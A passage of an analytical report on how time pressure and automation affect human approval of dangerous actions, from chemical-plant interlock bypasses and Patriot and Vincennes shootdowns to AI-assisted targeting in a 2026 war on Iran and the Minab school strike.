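Managers had set no specific deadline for the restart, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found other signs of pressure. Stocks of methomyl were running low while worldwide demand for the pesticide made from it grew. Staff and contractors had worked around the clock to finish the upgrade, and operators said they were looking forward to a normal routine. The logs show a plan to start the first part of the unit on Monday 25 August, though staff had not finished testing the controls. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* reports that investigators concluded Bayer restarted too early, under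 pressure to resume production.

In testimony to Congress in 2009, before the investigation was complete, the Board's chairman said that operators had to bypass the interlocks because the vessel's heater was inadequate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* quotes him as saying that the practice was "longstanding and was known to Bayer managers and engineers", so the pressure to restart does not explain how it began. As with the British Rail couplings, the equipment did not fit the rule. Managers who knew of the practice and let it continue had in effect accepted it, even though the password was supposed to prevent it.

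The chairman also said that operators worked shifts of at least 12 hours and that some worked seven days a week. Fatigue may therefore have contributed to their errors, separately from any time pressure.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed the explosion to departures from the start-up procedure, including bypassing critical safety devices. It also identified an inadequate safety review before the restart, poor training on the new control system and malfunctioning equipment. An active temperature interlock would have blocked the feed to the cold vessel. But the heater could not get the vessel hot enough, so the operators would then have been unable to start the unit.

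### How common are bypasses, and how often do they cause harm?

A 2006 survey by HVBG, the federation of German industrial accident insurers, suggested that workers permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The figure comes from questionnaires rather than inspections. It may also be a poor guide to chemical plants, because a machine guard can slow a worker down on every piece, whereas operators may not notice a reactor interlock for months.

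Comparable public figures for chemical plants are hard to find, and many plants may be unable to produce them because some bypasses leave no record. At Illiopolis, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found other protections that staff could easily disable. A toggle switch turned off the gas detectors, and its position was the only sign that they were off. Wooden blocks that could stop the water sprays from starting hung beside the valves, where anyone could use them.

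Accident reports cannot fill this gap. The rate at which bypasses cause harm is:

harm rate = bypasses that lead to harm ÷ all bypasses

Investigators see bypasses that led to explosions but almost none of the others, so they can't tell from accident reports alone how often a bypass leads to an explosion. The reports on three explosions would be the same whether there had been 300 bypasses, a rate of 1 in 100, or 300,000, a rate of 1 in 100,000.

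Investigators also choose their cases for severity. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated the Sterigenics explosion because it was serious and could have killed people working nearby. If a technician had skipped the washes after a test with very little gas, there might have been no explosion and no investigation. At Bayer, the description of bypassing as a "longstanding" practice implies that there were earlier bypasses that did not destroy the vessel, but nobody has published how many.

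Bypasses that prevented harm are also missing from accident investigations. The hoses at Illiopolis were there to let operators relieve a runaway reactor. If someone used one with permission and prevented a release, there would have been no accident to investigate. Without a count of such cases, nobody can say whether the hoses had prevented more harm than they caused before 2004.

A plant that logged every bypass could estimate the risk better, but a clean record would at first be weak evidence of safety. After 300 bypasses without harm, managers could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 bypasses cause harm, which is not very reassuring when one event can kill five people.

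The log would also have to record when each bypass happened, because bypasses tend to happen at dangerous times. Sterigenics staff skipped the washes after a repair, and Bayer's operators bypassed interlocks during a difficult start-up. Suppose the interlock on the invented solvent tank is off for 10 per cent of the year, but on half of the occasions when the level rises dangerously. The chance that both layers fail on such an occasion is then about 1 in 20, not the 1 in 92 calculated earlier. A manager who looked only at the hours of bypass would underestimate the risk more than fourfold.

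Accident reports are good evidence of how a protection fails. The three cases here show that a supervisor's permission is a weak check if operators can act without it, if the supervisor shares their misunderstanding, or if managers already tolerate bypassing protections. The cases give little evidence that people had only seconds to decide when they bypassed a protection. The clearest pressure was at Bayer, where the need for more methomyl grew over weeks.

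### AI advice in the control room

Software that analyses every alarm and proposes a single cause could help with a flood of alarms like the one at Milford Haven. An operator who accepted its diagnosis would be treating hundreds of alarms as one decision and deferring to a machine. That could still be an improvement, because nobody was going to judge each alarm separately when one arrived every 2.3 seconds.

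The diagnosis could be wrong if the readings behind it were wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and software that relied on the same signal could make the same mistake as the operators. The software or the operators would need other evidence to catch the mistake, such as a level that kept rising although liquid was supposedly draining away.

The evidence on how operators use such advice comes from simulators, and there seem to be no published figures on how often operators in working plants follow wrong advice. In a study published in 2024, Joseph Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested a decision-support system on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The system estimated how a fault would develop and displayed the procedure most likely to deal with it, so operators did not have to search for one. This saves time, but an operator who searches may also find evidence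 that the recommended procedure is wrong. To measure how many errors operators miss because they don't search, researchers would have to make the system give bad advice on purpose, as Skitka did with her students.

Simulators also leave out much of the pressure that Bayer's staff described. Participants in an experiment lose nothing by shutting down a plant that is working normally, and they may expect a fault because the researchers invited them to deal with one. Operators at work may go months without a serious fault, and an unnecessary shutdown can be very expensive. They may therefore be slower than participants to accept advice to shut down, and quicker to accept advice to keep running.

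## How have air defence crews used automated identification when they had seconds to decide?

Air defence crews may have to fire, or hold fire, before they know what is approaching. Unlike plant operators, who can often shut a process down while they look for a fault, they cannot pause an incoming aircraft or missile. Their best-documented failures are from 2003, when US Army crews accepted a computer's wrong classifications and fired on friendly aircraft, and from 1988, when the crew of a US Navy cruiser acted against correct data on their screens.

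### From radar contact to launch

The US Army's Patriot system consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The radar detects an object and records its movement as a track. A computer classifies the track by comparing its speed, course and flight path with stored descriptions of threats. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the system sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

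*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and ambiguous tracks are common, so early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles and crews had too little time to handle each step themselves. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after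 the war. By 2002, the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default, as Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 comparison of the Army and the Navy.

### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals) heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no answer. Its crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

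The inquiry found several reasons why the crew had little evidence against the computer:

- The stored description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered types from around the world and not just the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
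- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The crew's IFF query added little as an independent check, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as hostile.

Waiting was the most useful check the crew had left, as the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the crew could have died if they had waited and the target had really been a missile, and their instructors had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had also focused on recognising generic threats and given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

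The crew accepted the machine's classification, but this was not clearly bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because they could see very little evidence against it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules of engagement. The British inquiry found those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from this kind of mistake.

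### The Navy F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they put the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare, but the launchers were in automatic mode, so the first available one fired as soon as it was ready. Using its own seeker, the missile found a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

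Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under stress. In either case, nobody made a separate decision to fire. The standby arrangement was meant to add human approval, but it gave the same order two meanings, "prepare" and "shoot". Commanders themselves had made this change, but their authorisation did not ensure that everyone understood its consequences.

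The official account differs in places from Hawley's. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command's investigators found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. In Hawley's account, the computer tracked a missile that was not there, and the jet was simply in the wrong place. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. The public summary did not identify the violations, so it is impossible to say whether any of them was an unauthorised change of setting.

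An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. He does not say how long the director had, but he writes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short to seek permission from higher command.

### Why did the crews trust the computer?

Trusting the system had worked well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

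Friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraq's missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days the panel examined, and Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,500 sorties. But the crews made only 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were against friends. When enemy missiles are this rare, an identification system can be right about almost every friendly aircraft and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of the cases where someone fires.

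The Defense Science Board found that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, which did not happen in this war. It also found that the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and it called for more operator control. A crew that understood these limits would have wanted more evidence before firing on a lone track, especially one outside a heavy attack.

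A human approver would not necessarily have prevented the shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. The Tornado shootdown seems to have been one of these because, according to the British inquiry, the crew decided to launch.

Hawley blames the way the Army prepared its operators. Training relied on rote drills, and after 1991 the Army had shortened it and reduced the experience level of crews. The work also made vigilance difficult. An Army general described it to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator may spend much of that minute working out what is happening.

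Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he might be inclined to see the shootdowns as support for his prediction. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training. None of the three compared crews with different training or deadlines, so their evidence cannot show how much either factor mattered.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes disaster partly to how the US military buys and develops software. Hawley's experience gives this some support. He describes officials fixing the requirements early and leaving most realistic testing until it is too late to change the design. On this view, the crews' lack of time mattered because earlier decisions had left them with misleading classifications that were hard to check.

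After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the delay would have done. The Army later taught operators to question the computer's classifications and to practise with cases like those of 2003. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors recurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

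### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

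The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that the warship's captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the airliner, which was in the air for seven minutes. The aircraft was approaching at five or six miles a minute, and he wanted to act before it came much nearer than ten miles. He was also directing a battle at sea with one of his guns out of action, and the aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings.

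Soon after the airliner took off, an operator sent an IFF query, saw a code that Iranian F-14s used and announced an F-14. The airliner was not transmitting that code. The operator's equipment was still set to the range of the airport and may have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the identification.

The second error concerned altitude. The captain received correct altitude figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. The aircraft was actually climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. He made his decision only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

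Analysts later found that the Aegis sensor data had been accurate. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, could not fully explain why the crew had reported the opposite of what the data showed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, he concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

### What kind of error was it?

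The crew had correct automated information but acted on an incorrect human report, so the altitude error is a case of under-reliance. It is not the clearest case, because they may have misread the figures without deciding to distrust them. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose review accompanies the official investigation, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. On his account, the crew had correct readings of height, speed and position, but no correct identification to reject.

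Either version is evidence against the claim that haste always makes people defer to machines, because the crew had only seconds and still believed a colleague over the altitude on their screens.

The same crew had also relied too much on a machine a few minutes earlier, when an operator trusted an IFF code that came from the wrong aircraft. The most likely link between the two errors is that hurried people use the quickest answer, which also fits the deadline experiments. The Patriot crew used the symbol on the radar screen, and the Vincennes crew used the spoken word "descending", which fitted the attack that everyone in the control room already expected. To check whether the aircraft was descending, an officer would have had to find its altitude on a console and compare it with an earlier reading, because the large shared display did not show whether an aircraft was going up or down. The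 chairman recommended that designers consider adding this to the display. According to Department of Defense records, he also asked for a display that would separate vital information from the rest.

The chairman doubted that the altitude error decided the outcome. He argued that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and that the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label. If he was right, relying on the altitude Aegis showed might not have saved the airliner. But his judgement supported a captain in his own armed forces, and Fogarty concluded that the distorted data played a larger role.

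### How do the Army and the Navy differ?

Patriot and Aegis have similar capabilities, including firing without human input, but the services used them differently. Kahn and colleagues use this comparison to argue that an organisation can build in a preference for relying on the machine or on the person.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even in an automatic mode |
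| Training | Drills that encouraged trust in the system | Warnings that equipment such as IFF may fail |
| Error in the best-known failure | Crews accepted wrong classifications | The crew acted against correct data |

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The comparison covers only a few incidents, 15 years apart, in which the crews had different tasks. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it is not evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned. Under the same manual, sailors must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF response. A service that prefers human judgement may therefore still give its people a fixed rule for when they have no time to judge.

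Aegis and Patriot also differed in design. Aegis crews could turn on automatic functions separately, for example to send IFF queries only within a chosen area. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the process. Patriot's design may explain some of what looks like Army culture.

### The aircraft-identification experiments

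Experiments can show how often people follow wrong identifications, which a few disasters cannot. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and that those who knew a lot were less likely to. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

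Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they completed ten rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers described each adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

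For a fair comparison, the researchers matched the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted wrong AI advice only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
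| Rounds in which people switched to wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, so this error was impossible. The last row, from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, is a better measure of the risk from bad advice. By either measure, the cadets made the error less than half as often.

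Kahn and colleagues also report that people in both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that under-reliance was the more common problem. This figure is probably too high. If the AI was right in half of the public's 1,592 rounds, the 718 cases that the paper counts as rejections would be about 90 per cent of the AI's correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

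The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they could do the task. The matched public scored 52 per cent in practice, when guessing would have scored about 50, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill was not the only cause. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible at work, but in this experiment the well-tested advisers were no more accurate than the others.

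We can infer little about serving crews from these results. The cadets were students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They also took part three years after the public did, and AI tools became much more familiar in that time. The experiment did not separate time pressure from difficulty, because the researchers varied the time limit along with how much of the aircraft was hidden, and nobody received advice without a time limit. The 18.2 and 8.3 per cent rates therefore apply to hurried decisions, but do not show how much of the error was due to time pressure.

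The participants may also have been more independent than a real crew because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the computer's classification first. Answering first weakened the effect of time pressure in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment.

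## What happens to human approval when AI speeds up target selection?

Air defence crews are short of time because they face an incoming threat. Officers who plan strikes on buildings often have days or weeks, so their pressure comes mainly from the number of targets their commanders want. Software can now find and rank targets much faster than analysts, but a person must still approve them. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was reportedly the first in which the US military used AI on a large scale to select targets. On the first morning, a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab.

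### From intelligence record to strike

A planned strike usually begins with a database record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps records on thousands of locations, and each record has an agency responsible for updating it. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), officers then nominate a location as a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it.

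Analysts can also vet a target by checking that the intelligence about it is still correct. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes this step as optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

Palantir's Maven Smart System speeds up several of these steps. It combines surveillance, sensor and intelligence data on one screen. The Washington Post reports that while officers were planning the Iran campaign, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Part of it ran on Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Officials said Maven also helped to choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central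 Command, said AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

Vetting is harder to speed up because it depends on recent evidence. Software can find, rank and display a ten-year-old record in seconds, but this does not make the record more accurate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first work on Maven, told The Washington Post that supplying the model with current, accurate data was the biggest challenge.

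An invented example shows how preparing targets faster can leave less time to vet each one. Ten analysts each work 12 hours a day, and every target takes 50 minutes to prepare and 10 to vet, so together they complete 120 targets a day. Software then cuts preparation to two minutes, which would let them complete 600 a day while still spending 10 minutes vetting each target. But their commander has seen how fast the software is and asks for 1,000. Preparing that many takes 2,000 of the team's 7,200 minutes, which leaves 5.2 minutes to vet each target, about half the time needed.

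### How much faster is target selection?

In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that a US Army headquarters using Maven in exercises worked about as efficiently with roughly 20 people as the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had with more than 2,000. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported the same year that a targeting officer at that headquarters could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which would cut his average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Both results come from a unit that was helping to develop the system, and neither measures how many bad targets were approved.

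*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that strikes in the Iran campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The Washington Post gives Central Command's total as 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day. The table shows how much review time each target would get if reviewers worked around the clock and started only when the war did.

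| Period | Targets hit per day | Time per target, one reviewer | Time per target, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| First 12 days | About 460 | 3 minutes | 31 minutes |
| First month | About 430 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |

The totals may not count the same strikes, because O'Connor describes a joint US and Israeli campaign while the 5,500 covers US forces only.

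The table is a poor guide to how long reviewers spent on each target, because they could have started before the war. If 50 analysts had worked ten hours a day for the four weeks before it, they would have had 14,000 hours, or 14 hours for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. If they had to prepare all 13,000 of the first month's targets in that time, they would have had about 65 minutes for each. The military has not published how many people reviewed targets or how much vetting they did beforehand, so outsiders can't tell which of these figures is closest to the actual time.

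### Minab: a record that nobody updated

Satellite images from 2013 show the school in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a Turkish news site's summary of a CNN report, describes these images.

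Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults. Some later reports give an estimate of about 120 children.

An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody corrected its record. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and the system meant to replace it is years late. In 2020, Congress's audit agency had already pointed out long-standing problems with the replacement work.

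The military had about ten years to record the fence and nearly seven to act on the analyst's note, so the pace of the war cannot explain this part of the failure. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A neglected database does little visible harm in peacetime, much as a bypassed interlock does little visible harm until the tank overfills.

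Accounts differ on what the missile was supposed to hit. One person told The Washington Post that the school building itself was an approved target because someone had identified it as a factory. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was a target. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that the military believed the site was an IRGC naval base. In all three accounts, the information was wrong, but they differ on whether the error was about the building's use or its location.

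### The bypassed warnings

According to Harici, both the old target database and its planned replacement carried warnings that the records needed updating before use, and a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen reports that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

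The commanders bypassed a warning, but this may not have been an unauthorised change. They had the authority to approve targets, and if vetting was optional, they may also have been entitled to proceed with an old record. In that case, they were in a similar position to the Sterigenics supervisor, who used a valid password to skip a necessary step. Requiring a senior officer's approval does not prevent a shortcut that the officer wants to take.

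The warnings were correct, so on this account the commanders relied on them too little, as the Vincennes crew did with their altitude readings. Training officers to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped with this step.

It is unclear how useful a warning on one record would have been, because Harici says only that the records for several targets were more than ten years old, not what share of all the targets they made up. If 5 per cent of the targets had carried a warning, a commander could have treated it as a reason to look again. At 80 per cent, it would have looked like a normal feature of the database, and he could not have acted on every warning without removing most of the list.

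Checking the flagged targets need not have delayed the war. Suppose 300 of the first 1,000 targets carried a warning and each took an analyst an hour to vet again. Thirty analysts could finish in ten hours, while aircraft and missiles struck the other 700. A recent satellite image might have been enough to recheck the school, where a play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017, according to The Washington Post. A commander might object that people and equipment leave a base once an attack begins, so waiting makes the strike less useful. That argument is stronger for missile launchers than for a building the military had listed for years.

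### How much did the pace matter?

Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war and did not finish. According to Harici, they began with moving targets and places that could immediately threaten US forces, and left fixed sites such as the one beside the school until later. This order made sense for keeping information about dangerous targets current, but over ten years a building can change from a barracks to a school. Checking fixed sites later would have been safe if they had also been a low priority for attack, but the military struck this one on the first morning.

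The evidence that time pressure contributed is better here than in most of the industrial cases, because people familiar with the decision attributed it to haste. But they are anonymous and may have wanted to shift blame to senior commanders. The pressure also lasted for days or weeks. The governor of the province put the strike at about 10:45 in the morning, roughly an hour after the bombing began, so planners had almost certainly chosen the target before the war. The 86-second figure is the rate of the campaign and is very little evidence of how long an officer had to consider this school.

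Fewer people were available to catch such mistakes. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team of specialists in preventing civilian casualties from ten people to one full-time employee, Harici reports. ProPublica found that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of target. These official decisions preceded the strike and would have increased the amount of work relative to the time available even without Maven.

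A faster campaign also produces more errors at the same error rate. If 1 record in 1,000 wrongly described a civilian building as military, the first day's targets would include about one such building and the first month's about 13. Reviewers would have to find 12 of the 13 to keep the expected number for the month at one.

Speed may have had benefits too. Two people familiar with Maven and Claude told The Washington Post that the tools had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which could have saved lives among US forces and their allies. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. Neither point settles whether the haste was worthwhile, because nobody can observe how a slightly slower campaign that vetted its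 oldest records would have gone.

### The disputed role of AI

Nobody has shown publicly that Maven first proposed the school as a target. The Washington Post reports that Maven identified targets for the campaign, and that planners added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before it. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the school was one of them. A former senior defence official warned against assuming AI was involved. He said the US had spent decades preparing targets in Iran, and he would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

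AI could have contributed in several ways that need different remedies.

| What AI may have done | What a person could have done |
|---|---|
| Proposed the school from an old record | Checked a recent image before accepting it |
| Moved a target from an old list up the ranking | Asked why it ranked so high |
| Increased the number of targets without selecting this one | Limited the list to what analysts could vet |
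| Played no part in this target | Heeded the database warnings |

If Maven had taken a target from the official database, an officer who accepted the suggestion because it matched that database would have gained no independent confirmation. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had a similar problem, because their identification query repeated evidence the computer had already used.

Palantir declined to comment to the newspaper in March. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that the company later said there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with what CNN's sources said about old records and ignored warnings. But software can work as designed and still encourage people to approve more targets than they can check. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them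 may have been unable to keep up.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Human approval does not show that anyone examined this target, because a commander could have approved it after an hour's study or as one line in a long list. Approving a whole list in one act would be bundling if the rules required a separate decision on each target. No public account describes how the commanders went through the lists.

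Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The inquiry and the changes to targeting reviews

The military quickly learned what had probably happened. Cohen reports that within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. One source told CNN that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened", according to Common Dreams.

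The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. An officer from outside Central Command led an independent investigation and submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, 2026).

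Officials disagree about why the military did not order the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually review all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that omitting it was unprecedented for such a notable strike, and one thought the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage to itself. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay arose because failures going back years had to be examined. Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, so commanders who were still approving strikes could not learn from them.

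Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts had already suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This check could have worked at Minab, where public images showed the play area.

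Using software to compare targets with public maps would help more with old records than with bypassed warnings. If the software checked 1,000 targets and flagged 50, an officer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in a little over eight hours. If it flagged 600, the same checks would take 100 hours, and the officer would have a strong reason to dismiss the flags as a group. Commanders at Minab reportedly already had an accurate automated warning. Another warning will help only if a flagged target stays off the list until someone has checked it, or if there are few enough flags for officers to take them seriously. Central Command has not published data on whether the new reviews catch more errors.

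### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The best-known figure for how long an officer spends on an AI-generated target comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, described Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

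One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. For suspected junior militants, the main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. Officers also described strong pressure from their superiors to produce more targets.

The check was weak because it was brief and because it tested only the target's sex. It could remove women from the list, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male police officer or a man with the same name. The officers said that the army had examined a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. If two of the ten wrong names in every 100 belonged to women, the check would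 reduce the errors from ten to eight, and spending five minutes confirming that the other eight were men would not reduce them further. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft in seven or ten seconds had better evidence, because they could see part of the aircraft for themselves.

On this account, the officers deferred to Lavender, but it is less clear that they broke any rule, because the army had reportedly approved the general use of Lavender's lists after examining the sample. An officer who followed that policy was taking a shortcut his superiors had chosen, like operators at a plant where managers have accepted a bypass.

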